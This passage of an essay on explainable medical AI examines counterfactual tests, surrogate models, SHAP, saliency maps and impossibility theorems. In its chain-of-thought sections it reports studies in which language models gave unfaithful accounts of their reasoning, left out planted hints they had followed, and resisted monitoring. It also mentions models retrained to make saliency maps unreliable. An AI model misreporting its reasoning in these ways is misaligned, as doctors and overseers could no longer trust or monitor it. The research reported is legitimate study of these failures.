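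### Experiments on a model's inputs

A network is much easier to experiment on than London. When an engineer changes one entry in a record and runs the network again, the change can affect the output only through that entry, which makes this a very clean intervention.

In the tiny network, removing asthma from the woman's record has no effect on the label, but setting her breathing to normal changes it to "low risk". So the program printed "high risk" because she was breathing fast. This experiment doesn't require the weights, so a doctor who can reach a company's model only over the internet can do it too, if the company lets her submit altered records.

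Páez thinks the inductive base of such experiments is very weak. He also denies that they give people genuine counterfactual knowledge, meaning knowledge of what would have happened in other circumstances. He says true counterfactual reasoning is "purely theoretical" and rests on knowing how the model works.

For a single output, this is wrong. We can find out what the network would have output for the woman if she had been breathing normally by changing that input and running it again, without generalising from other cases. Climate scientists need a theory to predict what a huge volcanic eruption would do to global temperatures because they can't run that experiment. Páez seems to accept this earlier in the same paper, where he says that adjusting a lever, a button or an input variable is a way to begin to understand how a system works. He doesn't explain why adjusting an input should stop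 being a source of causal knowledge when the system is a neural network.

He has a better point about generalisations. In the tiny network, the effect of asthma on the score depends on how the patient is breathing, so someone who tested only the woman's record would be wrong about other people. A larger network has far too many combinations to test. If all 46 features in the pneumonia records were yes-or-no questions, there would be about 70 trillion possible records, and a computer testing a million per second would need more than two years. The real number is even larger, because many of the features, such as age, have more than two values.

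An engineer can have good evidence without testing every combination. Suppose she takes the records of 3,000 randomly chosen patients, runs each through the model with and without asthma, and finds that asthma never raises the predicted risk. She can then be 95 per cent confident that it would do so for fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients from the same population. This is stronger inductive evidence than most medical trials provide, because no trial can give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. The evidence would be weak if she had tried only five records, or if she wanted to draw conclusions about a hospital with very different patients. She could also miss a flaw that affects only a rare group, which is the kind that worried the team behind the original pneumonia network.

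Changing one input at a time can also miss causes. Suppose a network prints "high risk" if a patient is breathing fast *or* has low blood pressure, and a man has both. Changing either entry alone doesn't change the label, so an engineer might conclude that neither mattered. She would have to change both to discover her mistake. A computer can quickly test all 1,035 pairs of 46 features, but there are about 4 billion groups of ten. An X-ray with a million pixels has far more possible groups, so she would need a good idea of which pixels to change.

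Páez also objects, in the 2024 chapter, that these methods often treat inputs as causally independent when in reality they affect one another. How much this matters depends on what is being explained. Curing a patient's asthma might well change their breathing, but an engineer can change the asthma entry in the patient's record without changing the breathing entry. The objection is a good one against using these methods to advise patients on how to lower their risk. It doesn't undermine the claim that the breathing entry caused the network's output, although some altered records may describe patients who could never exist, and a doctor may not care what the network outputs for those.

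Páez also argues that with methods of this kind, "users know what caused the output, but they do not understand why". But this concession contradicts the access argument. By the standard Páez applies to the man who has heard why the earth is warming, a doctor who knows what caused an output *knows* why the model gave it, even if she doesn't understand why.

People may not take in that knowledge. Páez reports an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues gave some participants only counterfactuals about a system's advice. These participants were no better than those given no explanation at identifying the factor that had decided the advice, or at predicting what the system would advise in new situations. Even if the counterfactuals were all true, such explanations don't help a doctor who can't tell from them which factor mattered.

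A doctor can fully understand the result and still apply it to the wrong question. Suppose a network was trained on the invented records without any information about treatment. It would predict a 7.5 per cent risk of death for a patient with asthma, and 11.2 per cent if an engineer deleted the asthma from her record. The experiment correctly shows that asthma lowered the network's prediction. But on the ward, where this prediction might send her, 30 per cent of patients with asthma die, compared with 12 per cent of those without it.

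## Explanations made without opening the model

An engineer can learn something true about a network without looking at its weights by changing one entry in a record and running the network again. But doctors rarely see a list of such experiments. Most XAI methods give them a summary, such as a simpler model, a coloured image or a score for each input. These summaries are called *post-hoc explanations* because a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. Their *faithfulness* is how accurately they describe what the model relied on. As Oh and Jin point out, it concerns only the match between explanation and model. A faithful explanation of a bad model therefore describes the model's mistakes correctly. An unfaithful explanation fails the factivity condition even if the model is right about the patient.

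### Simple copies of a complicated model

An engineer can build a *surrogate model* by running many patient records through the network and collecting its outputs. She then trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to predict those outputs rather than what happened to the patients. She measures how often the two models agree on records she kept out of the training.

The rule "high risk if the patient is breathing fast, otherwise low risk" is a perfect surrogate for the labels of the tiny network from earlier. Large networks seldom have such simple surrogates. Suppose a tree agrees with the pneumonia network on 95 per cent of patients. A doctor can run both to check whether they agree on her patient, but they could agree for different reasons. The tree might put a woman in the low-risk group because she is young, while the network did so because of her asthma. The explanation "she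 got a low score because she is young" would then be true of the tree but false of the network.

Páez calls surrogates like this tree "global" because they describe the whole model. LIME, a popular local method, describes the model's behaviour only near a single record. It makes many slightly altered versions of the record, runs them through the model, fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, and presents the weights as the explanation.

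The weights LIME gives to a patient's details depend on how far it alters the record. Suppose a model's predicted risk is 10 per cent at any temperature up to 38°C and then rises steeply. For a patient at 37°C, changes of half a degree don't affect the prediction, so temperature gets a weight of zero. With changes of up to three degrees, it gets a positive weight. Each weight is a fair summary of the range LIME tested, but a doctor who doesn't know the range can't tell what the weight means.

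### Must such explanations be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) urges people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. In a passage Páez quotes, Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be that model, and nobody would need the original. For Páez, this is why surrogate models fail the factivity condition.

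This is a good argument against presenting a simple model as a full copy of a complicated one, since the two must differ somewhere. But an explanation of one output doesn't have to be a full copy. "The network would have printed 'low risk' if she had been breathing normally" is true of the tiny network, though it leaves out nearly everything the network computes. The one-rule surrogate also gets every label right without reproducing the scores. Rudin could fairly reply that a hospital with such a rule should use it instead of the network.

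Rudin's advice could be sound even if some explanations are true. The researchers who built the original pneumonia models chose logistic regression because they feared patterns nobody had found, and a true explanation of one patient's score would not have removed that fear.

### Saliency maps

For images, the most common explanation is a *saliency map*, which colours each pixel by its influence on the output. The simplest version measures this influence with the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, but nobody has to interpret them.

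A gradient can miss the part of an X-ray that led a network to diagnose pneumonia. If the network already gives pneumonia a probability near 100%, brightening one pixel may barely change the output, even in that part of the image. Integrated Gradients is meant to solve this by starting from a baseline, often a black image, and gradually turning it into the X-ray. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. With a black baseline, however, a pixel that is black in the X-ray doesn't change, so it scores zero. That pixel may still matter to the diagnosis, because air looks dark on an X-ray and a dark area can be a sign of a collapsed lung.

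*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) describes a check, introduced by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in which researchers randomise a network and see whether its saliency maps change. Some methods produced maps that were independent of both the model and its training data, so those maps can't show what the network learned. They may just trace the edges in the picture, which can look convincing because a doctor would also look at the outlines of the heart and ribs. The paper also mentions researchers who deliberately retrained a model to make its saliency maps unreliable.

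### Shapley values

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, a widely used method, applies them to a model's inputs. It starts from a baseline prediction, adds the input features one at a time, and measures how much each changes the prediction. A feature's effect depends on the order in which the features are added, so its Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders.

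Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of death for a patient with neither fever nor low oxygen, 20 per cent with fever alone, 30 per cent with low oxygen alone, and 60 per cent with both. For a patient with both, there are two orders:

- Fever first: fever adds 10 points (from 10 to 20) and low oxygen adds 40 (from 20 to 60).
- Low oxygen first: low oxygen adds 20 points (from 10 to 30) and fever adds 30 (from 30 to 60).

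Fever's value is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points, and low oxygen's is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30. Together they account for the whole rise from 10 to 60 per cent. But other models give exactly the same values:

| Model | Neither | Fever alone | Low oxygen alone | Both | Fever's value | Low oxygen's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 20 | 30 |
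| C | 10% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| D | 10% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 20 | 30 |

Now suppose the doctor asks what the model would predict for this patient without the fever. Model A would predict a risk of 30 per cent, and model B 40 per cent. Removing the fever would make no difference in model C and would raise the predicted risk to 80 per cent in model D. Model D is medically absurd, but a network can learn such patterns, which is one reason to ask for an explanation.

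Fever's average effect over the two orders is 20 points in all four models, so the values themselves are true. The mistake is to read "fever contributed 20 points" as "without the fever, the risk would have been 20 points lower", which is true only of model B. Shapley values therefore satisfy factivity if they are taken as answers to a question about averages, but few doctors would ask that question.

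Every patient has an age and a heart rate, so SHAP simulates leaving one out by filling in values from other patients. A long record has too many combinations of features to test them all, so in practice a computer tests only a sample.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorems apply to methods that score each input, if the scores have two properties. The scores are *complete* if they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline:

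sum of the scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The scores are *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the score it would get in a model containing only that input's contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust the methods.

The theorems also depend on two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the patient's value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the doctor is asking about. The second is that the kind of model can behave in any given way inside that range while following connected straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption.

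An example with temperature as the model's only input shows why the result holds. The model predicts a 30 per cent risk for a patient at 39.5°C, and its average prediction for the baseline patients is 10 per cent. Completeness requires the temperature's score to be the difference between the two, 20 percentage points. The score is the same whether the predicted risk rises, falls or stays flat around 39.5°C, because it depends only on the prediction at that temperature and the baseline average. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, since such a model might use only temperature.

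Bilodeau and colleagues then imagine someone who sees only the scores and must decide between two possibilities, for example that the risk rises with temperature or that it falls. *Specificity* is the chance of being right when the first is true, and *sensitivity* is the chance of being right when the second is true, each in the worst case over all the models allowed. They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

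Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would do equally well, with a half for each.

The result also applies to scores of zero. Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this conclusion doesn't follow, though they don't show that it was wrong. If the four risks in the fever example were 10, 0, 50 and 60 per cent, fever would lower the risk by 10 points on its own and raise it by 10 in a patient with low oxygen, so its Shapley value would be zero.

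Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data, which may not be the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, none of them about patients. They then changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

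It would be wrong to conclude that outsiders can't learn how a model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a pixel matters, meaning that somewhere within a distance δ of its current value it would change the output by at least ε. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the pixel, then trying n random values will detect this with a probability of at least

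1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ,

and will never raise a false alarm. For a 1 per cent change in output, a 5 per cent change in the pixel and L = 1, five runs are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. For ten pixels that might act together, such as a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at about 20,000 runs. A computer can manage that, but the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

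So the theorems don't support Páez's claim that people lack access to the context of an output. Anyone who can run models A and B without the fever can tell them apart, but the Shapley values discard that information.

### What later researchers did with the theorems

Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who cite the theorems, blame the requirements placed on attribution methods. They think completeness is too strict and propose keeping only linearity. They first decide what the scores should be for very simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build up to complicated models by addition. In one version of their method, an input's score is the model's average output when that input keeps its value and the others vary. If we apply this to the fever example and count patients with and without low oxygen equally, fever now gets different scores in the two models, (20 + 60) / 2 =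 40 in model A and (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 in model B. The theorem doesn't apply to these scores because they are no longer complete, but that alone doesn't show that they answer what-if questions reliably. With more inputs, averaging can hide differences again.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different result about ranking inputs by importance. When two inputs often occur together, as fast breathing and low oxygen do, one trained network may rely more on the first and another, equally accurate, more on the second. If the hospital retrains and gets the second network instead of the first, a ranking that puts one input above the other has to change to stay faithful. The only way to avoid this is to rank the two inputs as tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. Averaging the scores of at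 least 25 separately trained models made reversals rare.

Caraker and colleagues accept that this instability doesn't make a SHAP ranking wrong about the network it describes. If two networks work differently, true explanations of them *should* differ. Averaging can even make the explanation less useful to a doctor who wants to know why a particular model gave her patient a high score, because the average describes 25 models rather than the one she used.

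### When a language model writes its own reasons

A language model can write out several steps of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering a question. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used such chains. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 relied on the chain as an account of how the model reached its answer.

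We have good reason to doubt a model's account of how it reached an answer. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Lindsey and colleagues on the internals of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model partly used something like a memorised table of rough sums. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, and didn't mention the table.

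A chain of thought, unlike a description written after the fact, comes before the answer, and the model computes its answer partly from the text it has already written. The chain can therefore be one of the causes of the answer, and researchers can test whether it is.

### Removing the evidence a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The companies don't release these models' weights, so the researchers could only change the questions and compare the answers. Each model gave an answer with up to five steps of reasoning, and for each step it quoted the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer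 for only about 10 per cent of the steps.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they see as likely evidence that the stated reasons were unfaithful. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only eight wrong answers, and the difference for the other two models could be chance. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points when quotations were missing, so overall the removals seem to have spoiled more answers than they corrected.

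The researchers' test with hints gave clearer results. To each question they added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong. The models chose the wrong option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. In another test, the researchers showed the models three examples whose right answer was always B, to see whether the models would start to favour B. This had almost no effect.

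Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 licensing questions and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted the named concepts from the question one at a time, which changed the answer for 23.3 per cent of them. Surprisingly, the explanations did worse on this test when the original answer was right, with a share of 21.2 per cent compared with 39.8 per cent when it was wrong. The difference went the same way in all six models.

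Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language. Their results may also have another explanation. A question that a model answers correctly may contain several clues to the answer, so removing one makes no difference. When a model answers wrongly, it may be uncertain, and then almost any change to the question can change its answer. In their data, removals changed the answer more often when the model was also less consistent on repeated runs of the same question, so some answers might have changed even if nothing had been removed.

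### What removing one step can show

Removing one piece of evidence at a time can miss causes, just as changing one input at a time can. If any two of fever, a stiff neck and a dislike of bright light are enough for a model to answer "meningitis", removing one of the three won't change its answer. A model that cites all three therefore scores zero for faithfulness, even though it used them all. Barez and colleagues give a similar example in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, perhaps because it had more than one way to reach the answer.

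An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the model didn't need that piece of evidence when it had the rest. The model may still have used it, so Afolabi and colleagues call their 10 per cent a lower bound. Removing steps in combination would help, and five steps have only 31 possible combinations.

A changed answer can also have more than one cause. The missing words may have mattered, or the gap they left may have disrupted the model's processing. Even if the words mattered, the model may not have used them in the way its explanation described. The explanation could cite a patient's age as a risk factor for a disease when the model had learned that exam questions about that disease usually feature old men. Deleting the age would change the answer whether the model used it as a risk factor or as a pattern in exam questions.

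Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, used a more precise test, though not on medical questions. They chose tasks in which the intermediate steps completely determine the right answer. In one, a model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and then giving a total. If researchers change a tick on the checklist, they know what the new total should be. Across 12 models, answers usually fitted the models' own steps better than edited ones. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the answer fitted the model's own steps fell by about 18 to 23 percentage points on average when the answer given after an edit also had to fit the edited steps. On a programming task, the largest model's answers fitted its own steps in 74 per cent of cases, but fitted the steps both before and after an edit in only 16 per cent.

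This suggests that the models often worked out the answer directly from the question. A doctor who corrected an item on such a model's checklist could not count on the recommendation changing. The problem largely disappeared when a separate program calculated the answer from the checklist. In such a system, the checklist does explain the final step, but not why the model filled it in as it did.

### Leaving out a cause

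Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint-based tests of stated reasoning confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A network does many things at once, and no short text could cover them all. A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still include other things the model relied on.

To test this, they told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain wrong or right option, always one the model had not chosen before. They kept the cases where the model switched to that option without mentioning the professor. Then they gave the model the original question, without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written under the hint, and measured

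P(hinted answer, given the hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given the original reasoning).

The difference was above zero for all three of the smaller models they tested, on every set of questions, so the reasoning carried part of the hint's effect. With 16 attempts at each question, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once, though the others stayed below 50 per cent. When the researchers hid the hint in the question's formatting, more attempts made little difference for the smaller models. Their automatic check for mentions of a hint was unreliable, but two of their other tests gave similar results on cases where the hint's words never appeared.

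Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out is not the same as saying something false, but a chain of thought can leave out exactly what a doctor needs to know. Suppose a referral letter mentions that a colleague suspects a blood clot in the lung. The model gives three sensible arguments for a clot and answers "clot", but without the colleague's remark it would have answered "pneumonia". The arguments may be part of why the model answered "clot", but the remark explains why it answered "clot" *rather than* "pneumonia". A doctor who reads only the arguments may think she has an independent second opinion when the model was following her colleague. The model would have mentioned the remark in one of 16 attempts, but that won't help her much.

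The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to report every critical cause, but not every computation, and they accept that an incomplete chain can still be useful if other methods confirm it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is roughly how well people can monitor a model using its reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

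Exam questions also make stated reasons easy to test. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the available methods and judged faithfulness to be the weakest area. They found only one clinical study that removed steps to see what happened, and it used multiple-choice questions. Their search was not exhaustive, but the studies by Afolabi and colleagues and by Bolla and colleagues also used such questions. In an exam, someone has chosen the clues and made sure one option is right. A hospital record may mention the same finding in a dozen places, and a later entry may supersede an earlier one. To test whether a model relied on a finding, researchers would have to change every mention of it and keep the rest of the record consistent.

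## Understanding a model without a true explanation of it

Páez accepts that explanations of opaque models are not entirely faithful, and perhaps cannot be, but he doesn't conclude that they are useless. In the constructive half of his 2019 paper, he argues that people ask for explanations because they want to understand, and that they can understand something through a representation that isn't true of it. He therefore wants researchers to aim directly at understanding.

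### Maps and models that are true enough

One of Páez's examples is a subway map, which distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels because travellers find a tidy diagram easier to follow. It still has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges, or travellers couldn't use it to find their way.

He takes the general idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls some scientific models "true enough". People don't go wrong if they think of the world as having the features that such a model displays. The model may be approximately true, its errors may concern things that don't matter, or it may fail only in cases nobody cares about. Whether a model is true enough depends on what it is used for. A subway map is true enough for a passenger, but an engineer who used it to decide where to drill a new tunnel could cause a disaster.

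The map is weaker support for Páez than it first seems. An experienced passenger doesn't believe the tunnels run in straight lines. She learns from the map that she has to change trains at the fourth stop, which is true. If the map put an interchange at the wrong station, nobody would call it true enough. So the map shows that a picture can be useful even if it is false when read literally, but not that people can understand a subway by believing false things about it.

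Michael Strevens can accept the map for this reason, even though he holds that to understand something is to grasp a correct explanation of it. In his view, the false parts of a good scientific model mark what makes no difference. For example, physicists can derive the relation between a gas's pressure and volume by pretending that its molecules never collide. An informed reader correctly infers from this that collisions don't matter to that relation.

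Páez gives another example of what seems to be understanding without explanation. Someone watching an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, might understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards without being able to put the reason into words. This is good reason to think people can understand something without *stating* an explanation of it. But the orrery helps only because it shows the planets' relative motions correctly.

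### Four ways to grasp a model

Páez distinguishes several things that people might mean when they say they understand a model. Applied to the pneumonia network, they are roughly these:

- **Knowing why.** An engineer has told the doctor, correctly, that the network gave her patient a low score because of asthma.
- **Understanding why.** The doctor can also work out how the score would have differed if, say, the same patient had been older or had been breathing fast.
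- **Understanding the system**, which philosophers call objectual understanding. She grasps how the network's parts or inputs depend on one another, and so can do this for patients in general.
- **Functional understanding.** She knows what the network is for and which inputs tend to go with which outputs, but not how it gets from one to the other.

An alarm clock shows how the last of these differs from understanding a mechanism. The clock beeps because a circuit has closed, and also because its owner set it to wake her. A person can know the second reason without knowing the first.

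Páez argues that nobody can understand a decision without understanding something about the model that made it. To understand a decision, a person must be able to say what would have happened in other circumstances. In his climate example, people can't do that without some grasp of how the atmosphere works. He concludes that understanding why something happened is a local version of understanding a system.

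A doctor can find out what the network would have done by changing the record and running it again. Páez can reply to this objection that the doctor is only looking the answer up, like a child who uses a calculator for every multiplication and gets the right answers without understanding multiplication. To understand the score, the doctor would have to see a pattern in the results, for example that asthma lowers the risk the network gives to any patient under 70. This is some understanding of the model, as Páez says, but it is very far from understanding the whole network.

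He thinks that functional understanding isn't enough. Someone with only this understanding trusts the model like an oracle and can't tell whether the patterns in its old data will continue to hold. For example, if the hospital stopped sending patients with asthma to intensive care, the network would go on giving them low scores, and a doctor who knew only its purpose and past accuracy would have no warning.

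Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, would first ask what the doctor needs to do. They define a good explanation as one that enables its audience to draw the inferences they need for a given purpose. A man who only wants to keep food fresh can truthfully say that he understands his fridge. When it breaks, he says that he doesn't understand it, even though he knows as much about it as before, because he now needs to get it repaired.

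Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers found that clinicians weren't interested in interpreting the cause of the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support. This information doesn't explain a particular alert, but it might well help a doctor decide how seriously to take one. A doctor needs to understand more to judge whether the tool will still work after the hospital changes its procedures.

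### The house fire and the bridge

Most philosophers who study knowledge think that understanding *why* something happened requires a true explanation, even if understanding a whole system doesn't. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when faulty wiring caused the fire. The man doesn't understand why his house burned down, even if his explanation is coherent.

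Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, since relativity and quantum mechanics have replaced it, but it would be absurd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. Páez concludes that understanding why something happened requires the truth only in simple cases, where someone can list all the relevant causes. He finds the requirement very doubtful when people must rely on theories and idealized models.

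But the two examples differ in more than their complexity. The engineer might correctly conclude that the bridge fell because a rusted cable could no longer carry the traffic, even though she used a false theory to calculate the load. The man is wrong about the cause itself, and so is a surrogate that points to youth when the network relied on asthma.

Engineers also know where Newton's theory works and how large its errors are. Relativity changes the momentum of a lorry crossing the bridge at 30 metres per second by about five parts in a thousand trillion, which is too small to matter for designing or investigating a bridge.

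A doctor seldom knows anything comparable about a surrogate. Suppose a decision tree agrees with the pneumonia network on 9,500 of 10,000 patients, so its developers can truthfully call it 95 per cent faithful. If 200 of those patients were pregnant, and 100 of the 500 disagreements concerned them, the tree is wrong about the network for half of all pregnant patients. A doctor who hears only the overall figure will trust the tree far too much when treating a pregnant patient.

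Páez quotes a warning by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues that an approximation can mislead people who don't know where it fails, and he requires full disclosure of a surrogate's limits. He also reports their complaint that XAI researchers generally avoided testing where their approximations hold. So his defence covers surrogates whose limits somebody has tested and explained to the user, and such surrogates were rare in 2019.

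His other example is an economist who explains a rise in inflation with a model that can't be literally true. This is closer to the situation with surrogates, because economists often disagree about where their models apply. But that disagreement also makes it less obvious that the economist has understood the inflation.

### Idealization and deception

Will Fleisher develops the comparison with science in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He argues that post-hoc explanations can work like idealized scientific models, which misrepresent their targets but still help people understand them. He is replying to critics who call such explanations mere rationalizations because they come from a separate system that works quite differently from the model it explains.

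Emily Sullivan agrees in *SIDEs* (2024) that an explanation isn't bad just because it is false, since scientists routinely distort things on purpose. Sullivan wants researchers to check whether a distortion is part of a successful idealization or is deceptive, and finds that counterfactual explanations and leading methods for scoring inputs currently fall short.

Whether an explanation misleads may depend on who reads it. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows that she has left it out, why it hardly matters for a falling stone, and how to add it back for a feather. An engineer who reads a list of Shapley values may likewise know that they are averages. But a doctor who takes them for what-if answers about her patient has been misled, even if nobody intended it.

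*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* proposes *bounded factivity* for the use of AI in science, meaning truth within limits that researchers state openly. It also recommends testing the ideas an explanation suggests against evidence from the world. This is sensible, but it weakens factivity less than the name implies, because a claim that is true within stated limits is still true. The paper also rules out methods that do no better than random guessing. Given the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, that might exclude some of the most popular methods, at least for questions about how an output would change.

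Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring make a more practical case in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). They use Páez's point that false models can be useful, but accept the functional understanding that he considers inadequate. They say that a doctor who can predict how a change in the patient's data would affect the output has some causal understanding of the system, and can better judge how much weight to give it. They also point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgements, and that people rely on these experts anyway.

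The comparison with experts helps less than Hatherley and colleagues suggest. If a radiologist is usually right but invents her reasons afterwards, a colleague may be wise to trust her diagnosis. But the invented reasons don't help him understand how she made it, and they could do harm if he used them to decide when to overrule her.

### Understanding as successful use

If understanding doesn't require truth, we need another way to distinguish it from the mere feeling of understanding. In the 2024 chapter, Páez says people show they understand something by using what they know successfully. He draws on Henk de Regt, who treats understanding as a skill, and on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who equate it with the ability to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different. Repairing a system, improving it, profiting from it and even gaming it can also be signs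 of understanding. An advantage of this criterion is that researchers can test whether people meet it by setting them tasks, instead of asking whether they feel they understand.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think understanding has to be factive. Páez disagrees, partly because there are many claims about what would have happened that nobody can check, and that people accept only because a theory implies them. But an engineer can check such claims about a network by running it, so for networks the test of successful use restores much of the factivity requirement. The doctor may have learned from a tree that misdescribes the network's workings, but she passes the test only if the network does what she expects.

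Páez's leading example of a surrogate doesn't fit his argument. It is a set of if-then rules, by Benjamin Letham and colleagues, that estimated stroke risk about as well as an opaque type of model trained on the same data. But Letham's team trained the rules on patients' data, not on another model's outputs, so the rules don't imitate another model, and a doctor who masters them understands only the rules themselves. Rudin, who is one of their authors, advises using a readable model from the start, and the rules are a good example of that.

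The experiments that Páez cites also give surrogates limited support. He prefers them to explanations of single outputs, and reports a study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues in which saliency maps helped people very little in predicting how a network would classify new images. Brian Lim and colleagues found that rules from decision trees produced better understanding and more trust than counterfactuals did. But in the experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, rules helped people identify which factor had decided the system's advice but did not help them predict its advice in new situations, which is the task closer to Páez's criterion. Too few researchers run such tests. A survey he cites found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a study with users.

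### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

Experiments with clinicians usually score their diagnoses rather than their predictions of what the model will do. But a doctor can improve her diagnoses without understanding the model, by copying its answers. If she is right 70 per cent of the time and the model is right 85 per cent of the time, copying every answer raises her accuracy by 15 percentage points. A more informative test is whether doctors who see explanations reject more of the model's mistakes than doctors who see only its answers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* could not test this, because its participants saw only correct advice.

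An influential early trial did include mistakes by the AI. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on 457 clinicians who judged from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused hospital patients' acute respiratory failure. Without AI they were right 73 per cent of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps on the chest X-rays. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat maps. The small difference between these two drops could easily have been chance, so the trial gave no good evidence that the maps protected clinicians from the bias.

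Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, all with scans, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

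Some of that advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 per cent when it gave a bare diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, the step-by-step group scored 94.0 per cent and the bare-diagnosis group 89.6 per cent. This comparison left out some of the cases where advice could have made the most difference.

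Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice make this doubtful. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice in 30.4 per cent of cases and the bare diagnosis in 30.6 per cent. With the list of five, they chose the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list in 80 per cent of cases. Whether the explanation was correct had little effect on whether they followed the advice. The three groups didn't get wrong advice on exactly the same cases, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that radiologists used the reasoning to detect mistakes.

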